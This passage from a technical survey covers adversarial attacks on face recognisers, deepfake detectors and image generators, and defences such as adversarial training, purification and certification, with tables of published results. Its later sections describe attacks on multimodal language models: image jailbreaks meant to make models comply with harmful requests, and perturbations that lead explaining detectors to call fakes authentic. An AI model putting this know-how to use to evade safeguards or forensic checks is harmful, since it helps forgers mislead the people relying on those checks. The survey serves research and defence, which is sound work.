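The researchers ran PGD on pairs of photos from LFW, with ArcFace as the recogniser. The attack altered one photo in each pair so that ArcFace would score photos of the same person as less similar and photos of different people as more similar. An equal error rate of 50% is what guessing would give, and 100% means that ArcFace scored every pair of different people as more similar than any pair of the same person.

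| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | 2.6% | 61.1% | 98.1% |
| Denoising network | 1.1% | 49.7% | 89.6% |
| Rebuilding from 200 fixed patterns | 9.1% | 22.9% | 93.2% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 2.0% | 29.8% | 63.3% |

Rebuilding each photo from 200 fixed patterns looks like the best defence only when the attacker doesn't know about it. Ren and colleagues propose perturbation inactivation, which also rebuilds the photo but chooses the patterns separately for each one. This method held up best against an informed attacker, but the recogniser still did worse than guessing. When Ren and colleagues ran the PGD attack for 100 steps, the error rate rose to 88.4%, so the shorter attack had made the defence look stronger than it was.

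Some defences round values or make random choices, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient. This can stop PGD without making the system any safer, because an attacker can estimate the gradient another way. For example, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence as usual but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. If the defence changes the image only slightly, that function can return the image unchanged. Against a random defence, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs.

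These tests take a lot of computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA and EOT together to attack defences that clean sound recordings. An attack with 100 steps and 20 runs per step would run the whole defence 2,000 times for one recording. The study leaves one defence out of the adaptive test because each run needs three passes through a diffusion model.

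Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed warning signs in 2018 that are easier to check. A defence is probably just hiding its gradients if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, or if an attack transferred from another model beats one with full access. Perturbation inactivation passed these checks, and BPDA raised its error rate under PGD only from 63.3% to 68.2%. Testing with a single surrogate model can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could try many surrogates.

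### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, teaches a model to give the right answer on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as finding the parameters θ that

minimise the average, over training images, of the highest L(x + δ, y, θ) for any δ within the budget

where y is the correct label and L the training loss. PGD approximates the highest loss, so the software has to attack each batch of images before learning from it. With a ten-step attack, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. *StyleAT* (2026), which hardens face recognisers against attacks that change visible features, uses weakened attacks with few steps because the strongest version could make training infeasible.

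Training on attacked images can also make a model worse on ordinary ones. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) attributes this, in recognisers such as ArcFace, to distortions of the embedding space. A variant called TRADES makes the trade-off explicit by minimising

L(x, y, θ) + β · D(p(x), p(x + δ))

The first term rewards accuracy on the ordinary image. D measures how much the attack changes the model's prediction p, and a larger β favours robustness over accuracy.

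*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, by Adrian Serrano, Erwan Umlil and Ronan Thomas, tests how well such training works when the attack doesn't match it. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of face swaps and reenactments, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and the frequency-based attack FPBA at a budget of 9/255. PGD succeeded on 99.6% of images in white-box attacks and 89.8% when computed on a different detector. On images from another collection, Celeb-DF, attacks computed on a different detector succeeded 66.7% of the time.

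Serrano and colleagues then retrained every detector with eleven mixtures of adversarial examples. Each mixture made up a fifth of the training images. The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks for some of these mixtures.

| Adversarial examples in training | Same detector | Different detector | Same detector, Celeb-DF | Different detector, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
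| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, from several detectors | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, from several detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Training a detector on PGD examples protected it against PGD but did little against other attacks. PGD's success rate fell to about 0.1%, while FGSM and FPBA still succeeded about 30% of the time. Training on all three attacks cut the average success rate to 1.1%, but when Serrano and colleagues trained on two attacks and tested the third, the third attack succeeded on 30% to 36% of images.

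On Celeb-DF, most of the mixtures made the detectors slightly worse. The attack success rates on this dataset include errors that the detectors make even without an attack. The untreated detectors had an AUROC of only 0.80 on unaltered Celeb-DF images, which typically means misclassifying at least a quarter of them. The Celeb-DF test is also easier for the attacker than the label "cross-dataset" suggests, because the surrogates and their targets had all trained on FaceForensics++.

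The benchmark also reports a mitigation rate, the relative fall in attack success:

mitigation = (success before − success after) / success before

The printed mitigation rates don't match the average success rates in the table. For PGD training on Celeb-DF, average attack success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, which gives a mitigation rate of −10.2%, but the printed figure is +10.3%. For FPBA training, the averages give +10.4%, but the printed figure is −4.4%. Serrano and colleagues may have computed a rate for each detector and attack and then averaged those rates, which can change the sign, but they don't say so. The success rates are safer to rely on than the mitigation rates.

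All the attacked test images were generated against the original, undefended detectors, so even the 1.1% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the retraining. A fresh attack on the retrained detectors would probably do better, as one did against the hardened UnivFD in Diao and colleagues' tests. An attacker without access to the target can instead harden a surrogate and compute the attack on that. Shahjahan and colleagues warn that such attacks can still badly damage a hardened detector's performance.

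Little accuracy was lost in this benchmark. AUROC on unaltered FaceForensics++ images stayed between 0.94 and 0.96, and on Celeb-DF it rose by two or three points. Face recognisers have fared worse. In Ren and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised ArcFace's error rate on ordinary LFW photos from 0.4% to 2.6%. Another ArcFace model, hardened separately, got 57.8% of pairs right on TALFW, the public set of attacked LFW photos, compared with 57.5% without hardening.

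### Blurring and other simple processing

Gradient attacks usually rely on fine detail, so blurring a photo can weaken them, and it takes almost no computing. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) in which blurring worked well. In one track, teams had to build recognisers that keep working on attacked photos.

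The organisers used a public ArcFace model to compute two gradient attacks. SI-FGSM averages gradients over several scaled copies of the photo, and PI-FGSM adds noise in small patches. They also damaged photos in two ways that need no gradients, by drawing a grid of black lines over the face and by changing the most significant bit of pixel values, which shifts a colour value by 128 levels. They scored each recogniser by

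robustness = (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

The winning defence blurred each photo before passing it to FaceNet and scored 0.51 out of 1. It came from the team that had placed third in the AADD-2025 attack competition. The runner-up, which removed noise with a much more complex image-restoration network, scored 0.42. A recogniser with PGD-based adversarial training came last with 0.24.

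| Attack success rate | Blur and FaceNet | Restoration network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, grid of lines | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, changed bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| Equal error rate without attack | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |

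The crude damage did the most harm, although a person or a basic quality check would easily notice black lines across a face. Against the two leading teams, the same gradient attack succeeded about twice as often at dodging as at impersonation. The last column contradicts Tremoço and colleagues' claim that dodging was easier against every team. The recogniser in that column was wrong on 39% of ordinary pairs, so its results reveal little about adversarial training either.

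The blur's contribution is unclear because the winning recogniser was also by far the most accurate on unaltered photos, and Tremoço and colleagues give no result for it without the blur. None of the attacks took any team's defence into account, and blur is one of the easiest steps to include in an EOT attack.

### Purification

Purification rebuilds the image in the hope of leaving the perturbation out. The patterns in Ren and colleagues' method are principal components, the main directions in which face photos vary. A network decides which of 2,500 components to keep for each photo, and training rewards it with

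r = −‖x̂ − x‖ − λk

Here x is a clean photo, x̂ is the version rebuilt from a copy with random noise added, and k is the number of components kept. Keeping fewer components leaves fewer directions in which an attacker's perturbation can survive. The training includes no adversarial examples, so the network isn't tuned to a particular attack.

This defence helped against attacks designed before it. On TALFW, it raised the accuracy of Amazon's recognition service from 68.1% to 94.2% and ArcFace's from 57.5% to 87.9%. It also worked against a simulated forehead sticker designed to make 1,000 people look like one target to ArcFace. The sticker succeeded on 74.4% of photos without the defence and 7.2% with it, even though the attacker had redesigned the sticker to get past the defence. With adversarial training instead, an attacker who knew about that training succeeded 48.5% of the time.

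The defence removes detail, which raised the error rate on ordinary LFW photos from 0.4% to 2.0%. The rise was larger, from 3.3% to 20.3%, on a collection that includes faces in profile, because the components came from LFW's mostly frontal photos. The defence might still be accurate enough for a border gate that controls the pose, but it would not be for a system that searches street footage.

Newer methods use a diffusion model. DiffPure, the best known, first mixes the image with random noise:

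xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The model then removes the noise, and may remove the perturbation with it. A smaller value of a removes more of the perturbation but also more of the original picture. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), which applies purification to detectors of diffusion images, tests noise levels from 1% to 10% of the model's full schedule. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers can break such defences by computing the gradient through the whole denoising process, in segments to save memory.

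Purification may also remove the traces that expose a deepfake, because they can be as faint as the adversarial perturbation. If a diffusion model does the cleaning, it may add traces of its own to a genuine photo. Purification can be slow, as Gandhi and Jain found with Deep Image Prior, and others can use it to strip protective noise from people's photos.

### Flagging altered images

A system can try to detect and reject attacked images instead of trying to classify them correctly. This leaves the recogniser or deepfake detector unchanged. FaceGuard, which the survey of face verification describes, works this way and keeps the original accuracy for legitimate users. The check can also require little computation. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares an image's CLIP features with those of a fixed set of text prompts, and requires no knowledge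 of the attack or the model under attack.

The other track of the IJCB competition tested such checks on the same four kinds of attack, only one of which was in the training data.

| Entry | Attacked photos missed | Clean photos flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.2% | 17.0% | 0.9992 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.5% | 15.2% | 0.9967 |
| Team-Roma | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.9888 |
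| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

The winner, BioLab-0, was a small network that learned to identify each of the ten attacks in the training data and then added up their scores. Its AUROC was almost perfect, but false alarms would still be a problem in use. If one photo in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 photos it would detect nearly all of the 100 attacks but also flag about 3,500 clean photos. The two BioLab entries show that a different threshold could reduce these false alarms, since they use the same network design and rank photos almost equally well, but one flags five times as many clean photos as the other.

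Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, looked for a sign of tampering in deepfake detectors themselves. They replaced each pixel by the median of the 3 × 3 block around it and measured how far this moved the detector's logit:

score = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|

where T is the filter and f the logit for "fake". The filter hardly affects an ordinary photo, but it disrupts a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. In a pilot test with one simple detector, it moved the logit by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. The effect is almost invisible in the detector's probabilities, which are already close to 0 or 1.

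In a comparison of six detectors built on the same CLIP network, the best, EFFORT, separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.98 on the study's own attacked images and 0.81 to 0.89 on three other collections. The other five were mostly much weaker, and the share of CLIP's parameters changed in training didn't explain the differences. After JPEG compression at quality 80, EFFORT's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below EFFORT was useless. Many photos online have been compressed in this way.

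Two earlier ideas from the same study show how misleading a small test can be. One measured how cropping an image changed the outputs of eight detectors. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 in a pilot, but on the competition's test images it raised false alarms for 87% of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 and 7% of those at 90 or above. The other measured how unusual an image's internal features were. It separated the pilot images perfectly but detected none of the team's 1,002 attacked images in the full test set.

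Kim, Kim and Woo did not run an adaptive attack on the median-filter check, and they acknowledge that a perturbation computed on EFFORT could plausibly fool both the detector and the check. An attacker could optimise an image to score as real both with and without the filter, which is again an EOT problem.

### Ensembles and sturdier features

A perturbation that fools one detector may not fool another, so using several should help, though how much depends on whether the attacker knows which detectors are used. Kim, Kim and Woo wrote their attack for the 2026 ImageCLEF competition, in which teams both made and detected deepfakes. Their attack minimised a weighted sum of the fake logits of 12 detectors, with a perturbation limit of only 2/255.

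The 12 detectors each classified between 83.4% and 100% of the 1,002 fakes as real. Together they made 289 correct detections, so at least 713 fakes, or 71%, must have fooled all 12. Some detectors might have missed some fakes even without the attack, but the one with the clearest comparison classified only 8% as real before the team switched to a gradient attack, and 96.9% afterwards. The attack succeeded 57.6% of the time against rival teams' detectors, which the team couldn't study. It was also weaker when a detector cropped the face before analysing it, and the team found no perturbation within the allowed limit that worked both with and without cropping.

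Adding detectors of the same type helps less. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors that check how closely a generative model's autoencoder can reproduce an image. Their perturbations make a fake harder to reproduce, so that it looks real. All three detectors depend on the same measurement, and perturbations made against one also worked against the others.

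An ensemble can also increase false alarms. If two detectors each flag 5% of real photos, independently, a system that flags a photo whenever either detector does will flag almost 10%. Kim, Kim and Woo combined two detectors this way for their competition entry, which caught 99.4% of the organisers' fakes but wrongly flagged 43% to 57% of real photos. They attribute much of this to an extra rule, which also flagged any image that both detectors gave more than a 4% chance of being fake. On their calibration images, the rule had caught another 16.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged another 19.6% of the real photos.

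Shahjahan and colleagues tried to give single detectors better evidence. Their main addition is kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur:

kurtosis = average of ((c − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ over frequency coefficients c

Generators that enlarge images in stages leave a few unusually strong frequencies, which raise the kurtosis. The attacks by Abdullah and colleagues, which alter the generator, mostly shift simpler statistics such as the mean and variance. Shahjahan and colleagues added kurtosis and features from image noise and randomly rotated patches to D³, the strongest detector in their earlier comparison. Its accuracy on the main attacked set rose from 81.9% to 97.2%, with no adversarial examples in training.

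The new version had also trained on ordinary images from StyleCLIP, the generator used to make that attacked set, which gave it an advantage over the original. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because variants without kurtosis reached only 79.0% to 85.3%. Average precision against the noise attacks in the RAID benchmark rose only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.873. Training took more than two weeks on an H100, a high-end AI processor.

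In an experiment they call preliminary, Shahjahan and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on a simpler detector that they had improved in the same way. They adjusted fakes to match the kurtosis of real photos, and the detector's recall, the share of fakes it caught, fell by about 30%. Unadapted attacks had lowered its recall by 10% to 28%. The adaptive attack still caused a smaller drop than the unadapted attacks had caused in the original version of the detector, where recall fell by 53% to 88%.

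### Certified bounds

A certificate avoids the arms race by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, however clever the attacker. The most scalable method is randomised smoothing. As *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that answer with probability at least p, the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 length below

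R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is below one half, the system abstains.

If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is 0.99, then R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 1/255 gives an L2 length of 1.52, so the certificate covers a uniform change of less than half a brightness level. Most attacks in the literature use budgets of 8 levels or more.

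More noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. This trade-off is likely to be severe for deepfake detectors, because noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts each colour value by dozens of levels and would hide the faint traces the detectors look for.

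Face recognisers need a different version of smoothing, since they output an embedding instead of a label. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives one by limiting how fast the average embedding of the noisy copies can change, but lists the amount of computation needed for certification as an unsolved problem. For embeddings of length one, the average can move by at most about 0.8/σ times the L2 length of the perturbation. With σ = 0.25, this limit is 2.4 for a change of 1/255 to every value of a 112 × 112 face crop. Two such averages can never be more than 2 apart, so the limit gives no protection against a change of that size.

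Even a much stronger certificate would cover only small changes to an existing photo. It would not cover patterned glasses, a face redrawn by a diffusion model, or newly generated faces like those used by Kim, Paik and colleagues.

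## How do attacks on generative models differ from attacks on recognisers and detectors?

An attack on a recogniser or detector moves one score across a threshold. A generator returns a whole picture, so an attack on it tries to ruin that picture or turn it into a different one. The attacker is also usually trying to prevent a forgery. People who don't want to be deepfaked can alter their photos before posting them, in the hope that face-editing software will then produce something useless. Researchers call this alteration a protective perturbation and compute it with the same gradient methods that forgers use against detectors.

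### The objectives side by side

Let m be a detector's margin, f(x) a recogniser's embedding of photo x, r a reference photo of the same person, and G(x) the picture that a generator makes from x. With every entry of δ between −ε and ε, the goals are:

detector evasion: minimise m(x + δ)

dodging: minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(r))

disruption: maximise L(G(x + δ), G(x))

steering: minimise L(G(x + δ), y)

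L measures the distance between two pictures, and y is a picture chosen in advance, such as a plain grey one. Disruption pushes the output away from G(x), the software's edit of the unaltered photo. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, describe this as the common objective of most protective methods.

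A detector or recogniser has a threshold that determines whether an attack worked. A generator has no such threshold, so researchers have to decide how much its output must change to count as damaged. For a 256 × 256 colour image, that output contains 196,608 values. It can also fail in several ways. It might be noise, show somebody else, or look exactly like the unedited photo.

### The first disruption of face editors

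*Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) is the first systematic study of attacks on face editors that take an instruction as well as a photo. Earlier researchers had attacked autoencoders, which compress and rebuild an image, to make the rebuilt image show a different kind of object. Ruiz and colleagues wanted the output to be so visibly wrong that nobody would trust it.

The researchers had the parameters of four image-editing GANs. StarGAN changes attributes such as hair colour and age, and GANimation changes facial expressions. The other two, pix2pixHD and CycleGAN, edited street scenes, horses and landscapes. The researchers looked at increasingly distorted StarGAN pictures and judged the distortion very noticeable once the L2 distance from the intended edit reached 0.05, so they counted every output at or above that distance as disrupted.

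| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation | 0% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| GANimation, double budget | 1.5% | 93.9% | 83.7% |
| pix2pixHD | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, horses | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, paintings | 22% | 100% | 100% |

The budget was 0.05, which is about six brightness levels if the networks use the common pixel scale from −1 to 1. GANimation looks much more robust than the others, but the attacks in the table ran for only 20 steps. In a later test with the same budget and 80 steps, PGD disrupted 68.7% of GANimation's outputs.

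Attacks that maximised the difference between StarGAN's output and the intended edit changed the output far more than attacks that moved it towards a black, white or random picture. Maximising the difference from the original photo worked almost as well and needed one fewer run of the generator. Ruiz and colleagues also tried attacking each of the network's internal layers, as some transfer attacks do, but even the best layer gave an L2 distance of only 0.82, compared with 1.37 for the attack on the output.

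A person protecting a photo usually can't know which edit somebody will request. If c is the instruction, such as "smile" or "close the eyes", the perturbation has to work for all of them:

maximise the sum of L(G(x + δ, c), G(x, c)) over all instructions c

A perturbation can be optimised over many instructions to the generator, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises over many distortions. Perturbations computed for the wrong instruction disrupted 45.7% of GANimation's outputs. Summing the loss over all instructions at every step raised this to 53.8%, and using a different instruction at each step raised it to 75.6%. The last figure is higher than the 68.7% for perturbations computed for the right instruction. A perfect optimiser would do at least as well when given the right instruction, so the search in that case must have stopped short of the best perturbation.

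Ruiz and colleagues also tried to make GANimation return the photo unedited. Without an attack, its edits differed from the input by an average L2 distance of 0.0215. A perturbation computed for the wrong instruction reduced this to about 0.0003, and one for all instructions together reduced it to less than 0.00002. Returning the photo unedited would also stop a deepfake, but it would usually count as a failure by the study's own measure, because the unedited photo is on average only about 0.02 away from the intended edit.

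With generative models, blurring helps the forger, who can blur a protected photo before editing it. According to Ruiz and colleagues, even a slight blur can make a perturbation useless if it wasn't designed to withstand blurring, without spoiling the edit. They therefore computed the perturbation with a different type or strength of blur at each step. The result resisted blur about as well as perturbations made with expectation over transformation (EOT), which takes much more computing because it tries every blur at every step.

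Blurring the image reduced PGD's success on StarGAN only from 100% to 89.2% when the attacker knew the exact blur. Adversarial training of both networks in the GAN reduced it to 87.6%, and the two defences together reduced it to 37.2%. The researchers had the parameters of every network they tested, so these results don't show whether the perturbations transfer to other editing models.

### Attacks on diffusion models

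A GAN produces its picture in one pass, but a diffusion model needs many denoising steps. To edit a photo, popular models such as Stable Diffusion use an encoder to compress it into a smaller set of numbers, called its latent representation. They add noise to this representation, remove the noise guided by a text prompt, and decode the result. An attack can target the encoder, the denoising or the training of a personalised model.

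Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced a method that later papers call PhotoGuard. If E is the encoder, z the latent representation of a grey picture and y the grey picture itself, its two versions are

encoder attack: minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z‖²

diffusion attack: minimise ‖G(x + δ) − y‖²

The encoder attack makes the photo look grey to the rest of the model, but the model still follows the prompt. Given a photo of two men watching tennis and a prompt for a wedding scene, it still produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws, whereas its output after the diffusion attack had no suits.

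The diffusion attack computes a gradient from the finished picture back to the photo, which requires keeping the results of each denoising step in memory. The edits took 100 steps, and the full calculation did not fit on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Salman and colleagues therefore computed the gradient through only a few steps, and the attack still worked better than the encoder attack.

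The researchers measured success on 60 edits by how much the edits of protected photos differed from those of unprotected ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the diffusion attack. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because random noise of the same strength scored 82.6 although it hardly affected the edits. The test also favoured protection, because the researchers searched for a random starting point that gave a realistic edit of each unprotected photo, then reused it for the protected version. A forger could instead try many starting points on the protected photo and keep the best result.

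AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, avoids the long gradient by attacking the loss used to train diffusion models. Training adds random noise n to a picture's latent representation and asks the network to estimate that noise. AdvDM looks for a perturbation that makes the estimate as bad as possible:

maximise the average of ‖n − estimate of n‖² over random noise n and random noise levels

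Liang and colleagues wanted to protect painters from textual inversion, a technique that learns a new "word" for an object or style from a few pictures. Their attack aims to alter a picture so that the model would not recognise it as a real image. Each update to the picture draws one sample of noise and needs only one pass through the denoising network.

In a test on aeroplane photos, the FID between the training pictures and the generated ones was 54.0 without protection, 54.5 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, 116.8 with 4/255 and 186.1 with 8/255. If the comparison used the perturbed training pictures, as the study's written procedure specifies, their noise may have contributed to the increase. Forty updates took about six seconds per picture, while a thousand took nearly three minutes and raised the FID only to 211.9.

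A forger can also fine-tune a generator on a few photos of one person, so that it produces that person in any scene. DreamBooth is a popular technique for this. The person protecting the photos has to disrupt a model that does not exist yet and that will learn from the protected photos themselves. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write this as two nested problems:

choose δ to maximise the denoising loss of θ* on the clean photos

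where θ* minimises the DreamBooth training loss on the photos x + δ

This attack is closer to poisoning than to an ordinary adversarial example, because the perturbation acts through training. Optimising the perturbation exactly would require a new training run for every small change to it. Le and colleagues instead train a temporary copy of the generator on clean photos, use it to adjust the perturbation, train the main surrogate on the perturbed photos, and repeat.

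The test used 50 people from each of two photo collections, with four protected photos per person. On VGGFace2, the share of generated pictures with no detectable face rose from 7% to 63%. Among pictures with a detectable face, the average ArcFace similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. Protection was weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the share with no detectable face rose from 10% to 31% and the similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.50. An average of 0.50 would still be a match at the lenient ArcFace threshold of 0.328 that Komkov and Petiushko cite.

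Le and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge sets of six pictures generated from VGGFace2 photos. On average, they found 4.72 good pictures per set without protection and 0.42 with it. Perturbations designed to move the model towards a chosen picture had almost no effect on VGGFace2. Ruiz and colleagues had also found that moving a model's output towards a target was less effective than moving it away from the normal output, although PhotoGuard succeeds with a target.

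Later methods mostly combine these ideas. *DCT-Shield* (2025) sorts them by whether they attack the latent representation, the estimated noise or both. Like Salman and colleagues, *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes the encoder attack as simple but limited in the protection it offers, and the full diffusion attack as stronger but computationally demanding.

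### Access, transfer and who benefits

| | Recogniser or detector | Face-editing GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual access | Parameters, a surrogate or only the system's answers | Parameters | Parameters of a public model |
| Measure of success | Score crosses a threshold | Distance from the intended edit | Image quality, face detection, identity similarity or human ratings |
| What each gradient crosses | One pass through the network | One pass through the network | The encoder alone, one denoising pass or several |
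| Transfer | Varies widely, best between related models | Partial from one edit to another | Good between versions of Stable Diffusion, otherwise uncertain |
| Who usually benefits | A forger or impostor, or someone avoiding recognition | The person in the photo | The person in the photo, or an artist |

The good transfer in the last column comes from Anti-DreamBooth. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 left 62% of the pictures from version 2.1 without a detectable face, about the same as perturbations computed on version 2.1 itself. But these models are closely related, and *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that existing protections fail on some newer editors.

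Attacks on detectors and generative models also differ in timing. A forger trying to fool a detector can adapt the fake to it and try again after a failure. Someone protecting a photo from a generative model has to publish it before the forger acts, and the forger can then choose the editing model, process the photo or look for an unprotected copy.

### When a generator makes the attack

A generator can be either the attacker's target or the attacker's tool. In the latent-space attacks and redrawn portraits described earlier, the generator works normally, and the target is the detector or recogniser that later processes the picture. Guo and colleagues distinguish between attacks in which a generative model learns what deceptive images look like and methods that optimise a single image directly.

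Li, Xue and colleagues combine the two roles. Their method, AEGIS, uses one diffusion model to create a protected photo and tries to disrupt a different generator, M. If D(z) is the photo that the diffusion model rebuilds from its latent representation z, the goal is roughly to

maximise L(M(x), M(D(z + δ)))

AEGIS argues that a fixed limit per pixel wastes much of a perturbation, because it cuts off changes where the target model is most sensitive and allows useless noise elsewhere. It changes the photo's latent representation instead, so the strength of the perturbation can vary across the face. However, no fixed limit then guarantees how closely the new photo resembles the original. AEGIS can also work without the target model's parameters, by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs as query attacks on recognisers do.

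### Language models that accept images

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so an attack has to change a sequence of words. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the loss for an answer y₁ … y_T to question q as

L = −sum over t of log P(yₜ | earlier words, x + δ, q)

The attacker alters the image to raise the model's loss for the correct answer or lower it for a chosen one. Malik and colleagues found that the perturbation mainly disrupts the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers for the language model. Strong random changes to the image before encoding undid much of the damage, but the attacks did not account for these changes.

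Whether such attacks transfer to other models depends on their goal. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested images meant to make more than 40 open models comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were computed on but rarely on others, unless the models were nearly identical. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer poorly, while attacks on the input text can transfer. Making a model describe a picture other than the one it is shown has become much easier. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models described an altered photo of a pizza as elephants. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source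 MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Success rates depend on how similar the model's answer must be to a description of the target picture. In the tests of *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older methods never succeeded on six closed models at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9.

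### Detectors that explain their verdicts

Some new deepfake detectors are built on multimodal language models and explain their verdicts in words. They can be very accurate on ordinary fakes. *ForensicZoom* (2026) reports catching 97.3% of fakes in identity-verification data while flagging 0.1% of genuine images. But *HEDGE* (2026) finds such detectors generally less robust than other kinds, and says they tend to rely on a picture's meaning instead of forensic traces.

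An attacker may not need the finished detector, because many of these systems share a public vision encoder, CLIP. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, attacked CLIP alone. CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, so they could move a fake towards phrases such as "natural ISO noise" and away from phrases such as "waxy skin". If e(x) is CLIP's embedding of the picture, the main part of the loss is

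sum of (1 − cos(e(x + δ), a)) over phrases a for real photos + λ · sum of cos(e(x + δ), b) over phrases b for fakes

They tested six detectors that use CLIP or a variant of it, though not all of them explain their verdicts. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the share of fully synthetic images that a detector called SIDA caught fell from 99.5% to 26.5%. For two detectors tested on facial deepfakes, the figures fell from 90.8% to 9.4% and from 62.5% to 5.6%. In the earlier transfer tests, perturbations computed on CNNSpot had rarely got fakes past a CLIP-based detector. An attacker who starts from CLIP itself does nearly as well without the rest of the detector as with it.

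The detectors that explain their verdicts also began to justify the fakes as authentic. A person reviewing a suspicious image may notice when the verdict and the explanation disagree, so the attacker must get the detector both to label the image "real" and to generate text that supports that label.

*JECA²* (Qian, 2026) tested attacks on SIDA, a detector that gives both a verdict and a text explanation, using tampered images that SIDA had correctly flagged. Ordinary PGD changed the verdict for 72.8% of them, but the explanation often still mentioned signs of tampering. GPT-4 rated how consistent the explanation was with the verdict, and only 14.6% of PGD's successes scored at least four out of five. Qian's attack shifts the detector's attention from the tampered area to the background and also changes the internal representation of the text prompt. It changed 87.2% of the verdicts, and 87.6%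 of those successes scored at least four.

Changing the prompt's representation requires access inside the system, which someone uploading a picture would not have. The image part of the attack still changed 80.3% of the verdicts on its own, but Qian gives no consistency score for it. The attack also tended to fail when the manipulation covered nearly the whole face, since little background was left to draw attention to.

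The attack was weaker when transferred to other models. Perturbations computed on SIDA worked against FakeShield, another detector that explains its verdicts, on 38.5% of images. Qian also reports 45.2% using several surrogate models, but FakeShield was one of them, so that figure doesn't measure transfer. On three general-purpose commercial models, now several generations old, the success rate was 11.9% to 18.2%, compared with an average of 2.7% for random noise.

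## Can one perturbation mislead a face recogniser and a face-swapping model together?

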